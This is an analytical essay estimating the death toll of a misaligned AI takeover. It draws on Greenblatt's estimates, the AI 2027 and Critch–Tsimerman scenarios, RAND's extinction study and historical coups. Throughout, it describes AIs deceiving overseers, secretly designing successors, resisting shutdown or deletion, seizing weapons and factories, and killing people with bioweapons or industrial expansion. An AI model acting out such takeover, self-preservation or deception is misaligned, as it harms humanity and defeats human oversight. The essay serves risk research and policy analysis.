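At first, an AI depends on people for its chips, electricity and repairs. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI that killed everyone before it could run its whole supply chain would risk destroying itself. This dependence probably protects far more people than those who work in chip factories. The factories need mines, chemical plants and ships, and the people who work in all of these need food, so an AI would struggle to tell which deaths would stop production.

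An AI's need for human workers protects people only until robots can do the work. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes an AI that takes power in one country with human help, builds a large robot industry there, and only then attacks other countries and kills most people.

An AI might also spare people to keep human allies, as Greenblatt mentions, but allies don't always make a takeover less deadly. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A sizeable minority of people accept them as the new government, and a world war between these people and everyone else kills a large part of humanity. The AIs' side wins, and the survivors lead pleasant lives until the AIs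 have built an economy that doesn't need humans. The AIs then use the survivors and the rest of the living world as fuel and building material.

An AI that people trust might not need violence to take power. It could give good advice, take over more and more decisions, and become so useful that nobody wants to switch it off. Violence would give people a reason to turn against it while they could still stop it.

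A much stronger AI might not need violence either, because people would have no way to resist it. *AI can win a conflict against us* suggests that a weak AI might obey, one about as powerful as humanity might make deals, and a sufficiently capable one might try to take over. The essay compares this with humans and chimpanzees, and argues that humans would win even if all the chimpanzees banded together. This is a reason to think a superintelligence could win, but it doesn't show how many people would die, because an AI with that much of an advantage could either disarm people or kill them.

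### Whether weaker or stronger AIs would kill more

Greenblatt argues that a larger share of people would probably die if the AIs were less powerful, because weaker AIs would find it harder to be very sure of winning without killing more people. Stronger AIs could kill people more easily, but they would have less need to do so in order to win.

| The AI's position | Could it kill a large share of people? | Would killing help it win? | Does it need human labour? |
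|---|---|---|---|
| Much weaker than humanity | Probably not | Perhaps, but it would probably lose anyway | Yes |
| About as strong as humanity | Possibly | Often | Yes, for most things |
| Much stronger, but without its own industry | Yes | Not much | Yes |
| Much stronger, with its own industry | Yes | No | No |

The takeover itself looks most dangerous in the second row, where an AI might be able to kill a great many people and might need to in order to take power. Goldstein's arguments about war also apply mainly to this row. He says they don't apply to AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans, just as nobody needs a theory of war to explain what happens when a person steps on an anthill.

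In the bottom row, killing people would not help the AI take power, but the AI also has no practical need to keep them alive, so their survival depends on its goals, as described in the last section. Stronger AIs might therefore kill fewer people while taking power and more afterwards.

AIs can be strong in different ways, though. An AI that is very good at politics but poor at designing weapons might win quietly, while one with the opposite skills might have to use force. An AI might not need remarkable political skill if people were already keen to give it power. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, an AI takes control through ordinary lobbying and office politics. They think the story would still make sense if the AI were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist. But that AI has other big advantages, including superhuman skill at AI research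 and the trust of the people who are supposed to watch it.

Greenblatt's claim therefore seems most convincing for weaker AIs that can't wait, such as those that expect a rival to overtake them or their developers to shut them down. A weak AI that has time and is trusted could become stronger as people put it in charge of more things, and might never have to fight them.

### Failed attempts and many rogue AIs

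An AI can kill people even if its takeover attempt fails. Greenblatt lists failed takeover attempts and smaller attempts to gain power among the things that could kill many people before a takeover succeeds. An AI that expected its developers to delete it next week might try a plan with a 5% chance of success, because it would have little to lose. People could also die in the fight to stop the AI, especially if that meant shutting down computer systems that hospitals and power grids relied on.

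Greenblatt adds that having many different rogue AIs makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death. Suppose there are 50 rogue AIs, and each has a 2% chance of being one that would benefit from killing a large share of humanity. If those chances are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one would benefit (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

The chances probably wouldn't be independent. Fifty copies of one model would have similar goals, so perhaps all or none would want to do this, and 64% would be too high. An AI could also have a motive without the means, and other AIs might stop it because they still needed human labour or wanted people alive. But if one success were enough to kill a large share of humanity, the restraint of the other 49 might not help much.

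A failed takeover attempt that killed many people might also save lives later by convincing governments to restrict AI. But governments might instead build more powerful AIs to defend themselves, so the effect is hard to predict.

### A quiet takeover followed by killing

Critch and Tsimerman wrote their scenarios to answer people who hear that AI might kill everyone and ask how. A good scenario can show that each event could plausibly follow from the one before. Readers can also change one assumption and see whether people still die.

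Describing a scenario can't show how likely it is. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. Its outcome could be more likely, because other paths might lead to it. Stix and colleagues compared 12 concrete loss-of-control scenarios for Apollo Research and chose not to estimate how likely any of them was.

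*AI 2027* is probably the best-known of these scenarios. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. He and his colleagues held about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. They wrote two endings, and humans lose control in the one where an American company keeps racing against China. It goes roughly like this:

1. In late 2027, the company's AI secretly designs its successor to serve the AI's own goals. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials. It could plausibly launch a coup, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it works through the existing political system instead.
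2. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Hardly anyone notices, because the economy is booming.
3. In 2028 and 2029, the American AI and its Chinese rival use fear of war to get control of weapons and factories. They then agree on a joint successor, which humans mistake for a peace deal. Most diseases have cures, poverty has ended and people receive a generous income.
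4. In 2030, the AI's factories run out of room. For about three months it builds around people, but by the middle of the year it finds them too much of an obstacle and kills them all with biological weapons and drones. It keeps scans of their brains for study or possible revival.

The AI kills people about two and a half years after humans lose control. It has already taken power by then, so it kills them to make room for its industrial expansion, not to win. These deaths therefore belong with the deaths after takeover discussed in the previous section.

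The ending therefore depends on what the AI wants. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that it cares about human preferences about as much as most people care about the preferences of insects. If it cared even slightly more, it could take over in the same way and then might move people into shelters or build elsewhere. The scenario is better evidence that a takeover could be quiet than that a quiet takeover would end in extinction.

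Kokotajlo and colleagues call their predictions a best guess and say that predicting how superhuman AI would go is an impossible task. They have also changed their dates. According to Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, one later revision put superintelligence in 2034 and gave no date for human extinction. The new dates show how unsure Kokotajlo and colleagues are about the timing, but they don't make the predicted path less coherent.

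*How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) describes nearly the opposite course. The AI starts a war between major powers with fabricated intelligence reports, then uses biological weapons to bring down society. Once it has won, it keeps the few survivors alive in managed environments. Knowing how an AI took power therefore isn't enough to tell us whether humanity would survive, since a violent takeover could leave some people alive and a peaceful one could be followed by the death of everyone.

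### Starvation that nobody intends

People could also die without any AI deciding to kill humanity. Critch and Tsimerman sort every possible AI-driven omnicide into five classes, based on whether anyone meant to kill and, if so, who. They give a scenario for each class.

| Class | What happens in their scenario |
|---|---|
| Unintentional | A machine economy gradually takes over the land that people need for food |
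| Intended by states | Automated armies respond to each other's attacks until a world war kills almost everyone |
| Intended by institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a biological weapon |
| Intended by individuals | Small groups that want humanity dead use AI to plan an attack |
| Intended by AI | Two AI systems win a war with human allies, then kill the survivors when they no longer need them |

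A scenario goes in the first class it fits. A war that someone starts to kill some people counts as intentional even if nobody wanted it to kill almost everyone. Critch and Tsimerman say their five classes cover every possible omnicide. This is true by definition, but it gives no reason to think that any of the five is likely. The classes leave out extinction through falling birth rates, since nobody would be killed. Only the last class clearly involves an AI takeover. In the three before it, humans intend the killing and AI helps them or makes it worse.

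The unintentional class is a form of *gradual disempowerment*, a term Kulveit and colleagues used in a 2025 paper for humanity slowly losing control over systems it depends on, such as politics, the economy and culture. In Critch and Tsimerman's version, companies first use AI for correspondence, and then robots become common as helpers and friends. Some countries give robots legal rights. AI politicians win support because they give better advice and avoid scandals. By 2030, robots are taking over nearly all paid work. They later become the main producers and consumers and outnumber human voters.

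Farmland then becomes more profitable as a site for solar panels and machines. Suppose a hectare of wheat earns its owner $1,000 a year and a robot company offers $5,000 to use the land. People who want the wheat have to pay five times as much for it, just as they are losing their wages. Food runs short, pollution that doesn't harm machines gets worse, and people have too few votes to stop any of it. Most of the remaining people starve within a few years after the world stops farming.

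Some of the deaths are intentional, since the machines kill violent protesters as pests. But most people die because others used land and money in ways that were legal and profitable. Humans agreed to many of the early steps, including giving the robots legal rights, so it's debatable whether this counts as a takeover.

The weak point in this scenario is that someone has to let everyone starve. An economy that can cover the world's farmland with machines would be very rich. If feeding everyone took 5% of what the world produces today, and the machine economy produced 100 times as much, feeding everyone would take 0.05% of the new total. People who owned land or shares in robot companies would also be getting richer, and could buy food for themselves or others. When the robots in the scenario join the workforce, they promise to donate their earnings to charity. Critch and Tsimerman don't explain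 why none of that money buys food.

People could still starve if the machines had nearly all the votes and wealth and didn't care about humans at all. Competition could produce the same result if any company or country that set aside land for food fell behind those that didn't. But if the machines cared even slightly about keeping people alive, and could agree on a small tax to pay for it, people would have enough to eat, though they would still have lost control of their future.

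## Physical and historical evidence on how hard it is to kill everyone

An AI that had a reason to kill everyone would still need a way to do it. More than 8 billion people live on six continents and thousands of islands, and some have hardly any contact with the rest. Scientists can study whether a disaster could reach everyone. There is also some historical evidence about what happens when a more capable species, or a more powerful group of humans, takes control.

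### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND, an American research organisation known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist who worked on the project with an engineer and a mathematician, explained it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* for Scientific American.

The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction if anyone survived. They examined three hazards: nuclear war, disease and deliberate climate change.

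The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. According to Vermeer's Scientific American article, the world's nine nuclear powers have more than 12,000 warheads, which is too few to hit everyone directly or to make all farmland radioactive. Even if an AI aimed them at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer thinks some people would probably live through the nuclear winter and could rebuild.

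The comparison with the dinosaurs is only partly reassuring. A scholarly review, *Extinction of the human species*, notes that some cataclysms of the distant past might wipe out humans if they happened now. Nobody knows how much smaller a disaster would have to be for some people to be sure to survive it. Experts also disagree somewhat. In October 2026, a commission of the medical journal The Lancet assessed 17 threats to human health and judged that two of them, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, had "extinction potential" this century, though it considered both unlikely. The commission expects famine after a nuclear war to affect every region, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. That forecast doesn't contradict RAND, because a famine could affect every region and still leave survivors in all of them.

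Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) quotes the RAND team's view that strict safeguards prevent an AI from starting a nuclear war "at present". That could change if governments gave AI models a role in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, or if an AI broke into the launch systems.

The team was less sure about disease. Vermeer writes that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they heard about the outbreak, because the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way. The team couldn't determine whether disease was a likely route to extinction, but couldn't rule it out.

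The finding on climate change was the most worrying. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, even if an AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can also make far more potent greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years, and a smaller mass of these than the world's annual plastic production could make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The team added that it was unclear how AI would help bring it about.

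The study is weaker evidence for human survival than its starting hypothesis suggests, because the team examined only three hazards and came close to disproving the hypothesis with one of them. Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to kill everyone.

### What an AI would need

The RAND team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all four of these:

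- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means to launch weapons
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

A single attack would probably leave survivors, so an AI trying to kill everyone would have to keep operating after society had collapsed. Today's AIs couldn't do that without human workers, but RAND researchers have warned in a paper on robotics that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

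Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. An attacker could also combine several methods, so that no single one had to kill everyone. But the team argued that none of the three hazards would plausibly cause extinction unless someone intended it.

### Why disasters leave survivors

Many forecasters who think extinction is unlikely argue that people are dispersed across so many different places and conditions that even an extraordinarily deadly event would miss some of them. The arithmetic for a population of 8.2 billion is as follows.

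| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99999% | 820 |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the species. If he is right, a disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity to prevent a recovery. The last survivors would also be the hardest to kill, because isolation, good shelter or unusual resistance would have kept them alive. A disease that killed everyone it infected would still leave 8.2 million people alive if it failed to reach one person in a thousand.

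Humanity's survival would also depend on how the survivors were distributed. If 8,200 people survived in 820 groups of ten that couldn't find each other, most of the groups would probably die out. The RAND team also points out that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity might go extinct later even if enough people survived at first.

Sienicki and Sienicki turn this into a general requirement in their failure-mode analysis, an October 2026 preprint. A failure-mode analysis traces how something could go wrong and which safeguards would have to fail along the way. Their illustrative route to extinction has roughly these steps:

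1. An AI creates a hazard, or people create one with its help.
2. The hazard has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. The result is a catastrophe for civilisation as a whole.
6. Efforts to preserve people or recover also fail.
7. Everyone dies.

Some steps could happen together, and the catastrophe itself might kill everyone, without a separate failure to recover. But each step needs its own evidence. A demonstration that an AI could crash the financial system, or even cause a world war, would support the early steps but provide very little evidence for the sixth. Sienicki and Sienicki also include an outcome between recovery and extinction, in which people survive but permanently lose the ability to rebuild a viable civilisation.

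The analysis doesn't estimate the probability of extinction, so it can't show whether extinction is likely. It is most useful for finding gaps in other people's arguments. Many descriptions of AI killing everyone cover the attack in detail but leave out what would happen to isolated communities, such as a fishing village that nobody visits.

### When the AI is still there afterwards

The argument that people are too dispersed to all be killed is strongest for disasters that end. An asteroid strikes once, and a pandemic ends when it runs out of people to infect. Survivors then have as long as they need to recover. But an AI that had taken over could still be in power a century later.

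A month after RAND published its study, the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on such dangers, responded with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that groups seizing power rarely do so by killing all their subjects. They kill or disable enough people to end resistance. An AI could do the same, and then bring about extinction by any means and as slowly as it liked. Its control over people would also make the killing easier, because it could order some of them to kill others, as past rulers have done with quite simple weapons.

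A commenter objected that this changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of killing everyone. RAND did limit it that way, but a study with that scope can't settle what would happen after a takeover, because an AI that held all the power would already have most of what RAND says it would need to kill everyone. It would control the important physical systems and would no longer have to persuade people or hide from them. If it also had robots and its own industry, it could manage without human workers.

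The remaining requirement, the objective of causing extinction, might not be necessary. RAND's claim that extinction would have to be deliberate applies to the three hazards it studied. It did not study an industrial expansion that boiled the oceans or used up the living world, which Greenblatt and Soares think could kill everyone as a side effect. RAND's results suggest that this kind of threat is the most dangerous. The one hazard the team called a true extinction threat would make the whole planet uninhabitable, so an AI wouldn't need to find people one by one.

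An AI could also pursue survivors over many years. If an attack left 820,000 people alive and the AI found and killed half of those remaining each year, about 800 would be left after ten years and probably nobody after a little more than 20. Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years, so an AI could kill survivors far more slowly and still cause extinction by his definition.

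The steps in Sienicki and Sienicki's sequence that matter most therefore look quite different after a takeover.

| Step | A single attack | An AI that stays in power |
|---|---|---|
| People fail to stop it | Has to be explained | Already true, by the definition of takeover |
| Civilisation-scale catastrophe | Depends on how deadly the attack is | Depends on what the AI wants |
| Preservation and recovery fail | Survivors might hide and rebuild | The AI could prevent this if it had any reason to |

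RAND's findings are therefore much weaker evidence about a completed takeover. They show that killing everyone is hard for an attacker who might be stopped or who can't follow up. They give little reason to expect survivors if an AI with full control wanted everyone dead, or wanted to use the whole surface of the Earth. Soares and Greenblatt argue about whether it would want either, which physical studies can't settle.

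Dispersal could still save people in some cases. An AI might kill most of humanity while seizing power and then ignore survivors on islands and in mountain villages. If its industry stayed in a few regions, or moved into space before it covered the Earth, people elsewhere might live for a long time. The argument from dispersal also applies fully to failed takeover attempts and to humans who use AI as a weapon.

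Whether the main danger is extinction or loss of control also affects policy. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. He opposes shutting down AI development because people value its benefits highly. His recommendations would make an attack less deadly but would do little for people already under an AI's control.

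RAND has since studied the loss of control, which the extinction study left out. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes how he and Alvin Moon, the mathematician from the extinction study, modelled AI gradually eroding people's ability to set and pursue their own goals. Boudreaux worries that there might be no clear moment when people lose this ability, and that losing it could feel like a convenience.

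### Reference classes for extinction and takeover

Another way to estimate the danger is to look at how often similar events have ended badly. Those past events form a reference class. To estimate the chance that a new restaurant will close within a year, for example, you could start with the share of other new restaurants that did. Nobody has ever created a superintelligence, so any comparison is loose, but people often make such comparisons informally.

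The economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* and worked out what each would imply. He measures takeover as the share of resources available to humans that superhuman AI would control. These are his weighted averages for the first fifty years.

| Past events | Chance of extinction | Share of resources controlled by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more intelligent or newly capable species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
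| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Serious defects in products | 2.3% | |
| Governments and companies | | 20% |

Some of these figures are only stand-ins. The figure for products is the rate of serious defects, such as those that lead to car recalls, rather than of extinction. The 13.7% for inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms society, which is quite different from the chance that it controls a share of society's resources.

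Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the arrival of new species. Across all classes, his average chance of extinction is between about 0.03% and 4%, and his average for AI control of resources is between about 16% and 26%. The extinction range is wide mainly because he uses two kinds of average. For example, the ordinary average of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while the geometric average, which gives tiny numbers much more influence, is about 0.1%. Different ways of interpreting and combining the classes give an even wider range for extinction by 2070, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

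The estimated extinction rate depends heavily on the choice of reference class, even when the evidence is the same. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out after humans arrived, although researchers still argue about how much of this was due to the climate. If an AI would be to humans what humans were to these animals, the rate is 50%. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. If the right comparison is with an average great ape, the rate falls to about 6%. Averaging over all of the roughly 450 primate species lowers it to 0.1%.

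Those lower figures are more suitable for estimating the danger before anyone knows whether AI will take over than for estimating what happens afterwards. Chimpanzees are cleverer than most animals, but they never gained control over the fate of other species, so they can't show how such control tends to be used. Humans are a better comparison for an AI that has already taken over, though they are a single case. The same record also suggests that extinction doesn't have to be deliberate. Early hunters probably had no plan to exterminate mammoths, but their hunting and the changes they made to the land put pressure on the animals for thousands of years.

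Even so, a 50% extinction rate would probably be too high for humans under similar pressure from an AI. Humans are more numerous than any large animal was and can live almost anywhere, while mammoths bred slowly and couldn't understand what was happening. Freitas-Groff also cites a projection that about 16% of all mammal species will be extinct within 100 years, much lower than the megafauna figure. But an AI could change the planet much faster than humans have.

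The figure for earlier inventions depends almost entirely on an assumption. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero. To avoid concluding that the danger is exactly zero, Freitas-Groff uses a standard statistical method that starts from an open-minded guess and updates it. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the simplest version of the method gives:

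estimated chance of extinction from the next one = 0.5 / (n + 1)

Counting seven broad types of threatening invention gives an estimate of about 6%, while counting 80 separate inventions gives about 0.6%. These are close to the highest and lowest figures he gives for this class. The tenfold difference comes from how finely you divide the same history.

Comparisons with asteroids and exploding stars give by far the lowest estimates of extinction risk. Freitas-Groff thinks these estimates are probably too low for AI, because killing every human is hard to do by accident but easier for something that pursues goals.

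Freitas-Groff's most consistent result is that AI control looks much more likely than extinction. We can't get the chance that a takeover would kill everyone by dividing his extinction figure by his AI control figure, which gives about 24% with his ordinary averages and about 0.1% with his geometric ones. A 20% share of the world's resources isn't a 20% chance of losing all of them, and some AI control might even benefit people. Freitas-Groff calls the whole project rough and offers the numbers only as a starting point. They give some reason to take extinction seriously without relying on any particular story about AI, but they don't show whether a takeover would kill 1% of people or 100%.

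### Conquests and coups

Human seizures of power are a closer match for AI takeover in one way, because both sides can plan, bargain and surrender. These cases show that seizing power can cause few deaths at first, and that the number of deaths afterwards varies enormously.

The Existential Risk Observatory uses the German invasion of the Netherlands in 1940 to show how little killing a conquest may require. It counts 1,150 deaths in the bombing of Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million people. The Netherlands then surrendered. The invasion also killed more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers, but the total was still below 0.1% of the population. Far more people died after the Germans took control. They and their collaborators deported most of the country's roughly 140,000 Jews, of whom more than 100,000 died.

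In 1973, Chile's armed forces overthrew the elected government in a day. Official commissions later found that the dictatorship had killed or forcibly disappeared more than 3,000 people, about 0.03% of the population, over the next 17 years. It also tortured tens of thousands who survived.

The Khmer Rouge took Cambodia's capital in 1975, after a five-year civil war that had already killed many people. By most historians' estimates, their rule killed about another 1.5 million to 2 million people in less than four years, roughly a fifth to a quarter of the population. Many died from hunger, disease and overwork, and others were executed.

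Three cases are too few to establish a death rate for takeovers, especially when two of them are famous because so many people died. They do show that an easy victory is a poor guide to what the victors will do next. The new rulers' aims mattered much more than how they had won.

The comparison with AI could be too hopeful because human rulers need workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and depend on the same land and air as the people they rule. An AI with its own industry might need none of these. Outsiders or political opponents also eventually ended all three regimes. Allied armies freed the Netherlands, Vietnam invaded Cambodia, and Chile's dictator lost a referendum. After a worldwide AI takeover, there would be no foreign army to intervene and no vote that could remove the AI.

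The historical record could also be too bleak a guide to AI takeover. The Nazis murdered Jews out of racial hatred, and the Khmer Rouge killed people they regarded as class enemies or traitors. An AI might have no comparable hatred of anyone.

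## Worked estimates of how many would die

No AI takeover has happened, so any estimate of the death toll rests on guesses about what AIs would want and how they would win. Ryan Greenblatt made the most detailed estimate in his September 2025 notes for Redwood Research. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about 50% of the people now alive would die on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. He wrote the notes to explain why he expected far more deaths than someone else did, but he also finds it implausible that everyone would almost certainly die.

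Both figures use his broad definition of death, which includes unwanted brain scans, and his 300-year limit for extinction. He doesn't count it as extinction if people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something no longer human. An AI that later created new, unrelated humans would not undo an extinction.

### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt works through three causes of death: industrial expansion, a wish to kill people, and the takeover itself. Greenblatt covers industrial expansion in the most detail.

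1. He thinks it is 85% likely that the AIs have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, because they care a little or because someone would pay them.
2. He thinks there is a 20% chance that such a motivation isn't enough, for instance because the AIs are impatient or racing each other. That leaves 0.85 × 0.80 = 68%, or about 70%, in which it works.
3. There is perhaps a 30% chance that the motivation is large, meaning that the AIs would spend more than a thousandth of their resources on it. This would probably overcome most obstacles, so he lowers the failure rate from 20% to 15%. The motivation now works in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72% of cases and fails in 28%.
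4. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, so he takes off a little more.

He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. He doesn't explain the 15%, but it equals the chance that the AIs have no motivation to spare people, and he thinks AIs with full power and no such motivation would kill everyone.

He estimates that industrial expansion would kill about 30% of people on average. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points. Another 7 come from the 10% of cases in which a large share of people die but some survive, which implies that about 70% die in those cases. The last 7 or so come from the remaining 75% of cases, in which about 9% would die on average.

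He gives much less detail on the other two causes.

| Cause | Chance that a large share die | Chance of extinction | Average share who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| A wish to kill people | 8% | 4% | Not given |
| The takeover itself | Not given | 5% | 25% |

The figures in the bottom row apply only if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction.

The extinction column adds up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. Adding overstates the risk slightly, because it double-counts cases in which more than one cause would kill everyone. If the causes are independent, the chance that at least one of them kills everyone is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 22%.

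For the average share of people who die, he combines the cases with and without extinction:

expected fatalities = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The 35% is the average share who die when humanity survives. Greenblatt doesn't show how he got it, but his other figures give nearly the same answer:

- Industrial expansion kills about 16% of people when it doesn't kill everyone (14 points spread over 85% of cases).
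- The takeover itself kills about 21% when it doesn't kill everyone (20 points spread over 95% of cases).
- A wish to kill people adds about 3%, if 70% of people die in the cases where it kills many but not all.

If these risks are independent, about 64% of people survive all of them (0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97) and 36% die, so his 35% is consistent with his other figures.

These estimates assume that a takeover has happened. One reader had to go back through the post to check this, and at their suggestion Greenblatt added "conditional on AI takeover" to his conclusion. Without that condition, the estimates can be much lower. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 20% and agrees with Greenblatt about the rest should expect a 5% chance of extinction from takeover, and should expect takeover to kill 10% of people on average.

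### Why the takeover itself kills only a quarter

Greenblatt's average of 25% for deaths during the takeover is probably the least supported of his main numbers. He said in the comments that he was moderately persuaded by the argument that human coups typically kill a much smaller share of the country's people.

One reader objected that an AI wouldn't need people to rule over. Greenblatt answered that rulers who live off mineral wealth need very few of their citizens, and that avoiding bloodshed is often still the best way to carry out a coup. Another reader pointed out that such rulers have to worry about sanctions because they need foreign buyers. That seems right, and an AI with its own mines and factories wouldn't have this reason for restraint.

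Greenblatt's other, stronger reply is that an AI able to build up power gradually might gain nothing from mass killing. Even if killing did help, the AI might not need to kill nearly everyone. If killing 30% of people left the rest too disorganised to resist, killing 90% would hardly improve its chances.

Another reader thought the estimated death toll should be much higher because an AI might start a nuclear war to take power quickly. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than 25% of people, with fewer than a billion dying directly. The reader conceded the point after checking with a chatbot, whose answer roughly matched Greenblatt's. Neither had a model of what a nuclear war would do while AIs were fighting for control, when hospitals and food supplies might already be failing.

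### Changing one input

Greenblatt's result depends heavily on his 85% chance that the AIs have some motivation to spare people. One reader called his reasoning reasonable but put that chance at no more than 10–15%. They gave 1% to the AIs still caring about people because of their training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5–10% to aliens compensating the AIs for sparing people.

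Suppose this reader is right and Greenblatt is right about everything else. Someone who gives a 10–15% chance to any motivation can't also give 30% to a large one, so the failure rate goes back to 20%. The motivation then works in 8–12% of cases and fails or is missing in the other 88–92%. Greenblatt lowered his figure by about a tenth to allow for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, and the same reduction here gives about 80%.

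So the share of takeovers in which industrial expansion kills most people rises from 25% to about 80%. Nearly all of these takeovers would cause human extinction, because the AIs usually have no reason to spare anyone. Adding the other causes of death brings expected fatalities to nearly 90%, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

The estimate also depends on how often protection fails. Another commenter thought the opposite of Greenblatt, that a small motivation normally wouldn't be enough to protect people when the alternative is a whole galaxy. The table below gives the share of takeovers in which people have no effective protection from industrial expansion, before any of Greenblatt's smaller adjustments.

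| Chance that AIs have a small motivation | It fails 20% of the time | It fails 50% of the time | It fails 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 32% | 58% | 83% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| 12.5% | 90% | 94% | 98% |

Only the top left cell, which uses Greenblatt's own inputs, is below half. To expect most people to survive, you have to think both that the AIs would probably have some reason to spare people and that this reason would usually be enough.

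In a later comment, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity from 25% to perhaps 35%, and of the chance that it causes something like extinction from 15% to perhaps 25%. He said that much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction. He gave no new totals, but putting these figures into his original calculation raises the overall chance of extinction to about a third and expected fatalities to about 60%.

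The same comment gives separate probabilities for two reasons an AI might spare people. He gave 35% to the AI caring enough by itself, and 75% to trade providing enough incentive, provided that the AI cares about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, at least one would hold in 84% of cases (1 − 0.65 × 0.25), close to his original 85%. But he agreed with another commenter that they are linked. If humans, on reflection, wouldn't bother to rescue people in other worlds, then kindness towards weaker beings is probably rarer than he thinks, which makes both less likely. This link and the conditions on trade suggest that 85% is too high even on his own view.

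### Christiano's 2023 figures

In 2023, Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by smarter systems that those AIs go on to build.

He also gave a 20% chance that most people die within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The causes divide like this:

- 11% because of an AI takeover
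- 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism, either as a direct result of AI or during the rapid changes that follow it

Dividing 11% by 22% gives a 50% chance that most people die if AI takes over. This is approximate because a takeover could come after the ten years, but Christiano said that almost all of his takeover probability falls within them. The 50% figure also matches his comment on Nate Soares's post in the same year, where he called billions of deaths in a takeover "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". By "most", he meant more than half of humanity, and he added that the chance of that many dying was fairly close to his estimate of the average share who would die.

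Nearly half of the danger of mass death in Christiano's estimate therefore has nothing to do with takeover. Preventing every takeover would leave the 9% in place. Mass death is also less than half of what worries him. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within the ten years, by adding the 22% for takeover, the 9% for deaths from other causes, and 15% for mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia. In 26 of those 46 points, most people are still alive. (His 2026 figures are only for loss of control, so they don't update his view of how many people would die.)

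Greenblatt and Christiano both estimate about 50%, but Greenblatt's figure is the average share of people who die, while Christiano's is the chance that more than half do. If a takeover always killed 40% of people, Greenblatt's measure would be 40% and Christiano's would be zero.

### The chance that the species survives

The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic about extinction. In the comments on *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026), he put the chance that the human species continues past 2100, if AI disempowers humanity, at more than 50% and perhaps 80% or more. That leaves a chance of extinction by then of less than 50%, and perhaps 20% or less.

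His main reason is the familiar argument that sparing people would take few resources. He estimates that present civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, and that keeping the species going would take a small fraction of that. The possible motives he lists for sparing people include nostalgia, a wish to run experiments on humans, and promises the AIs made to win human allies.

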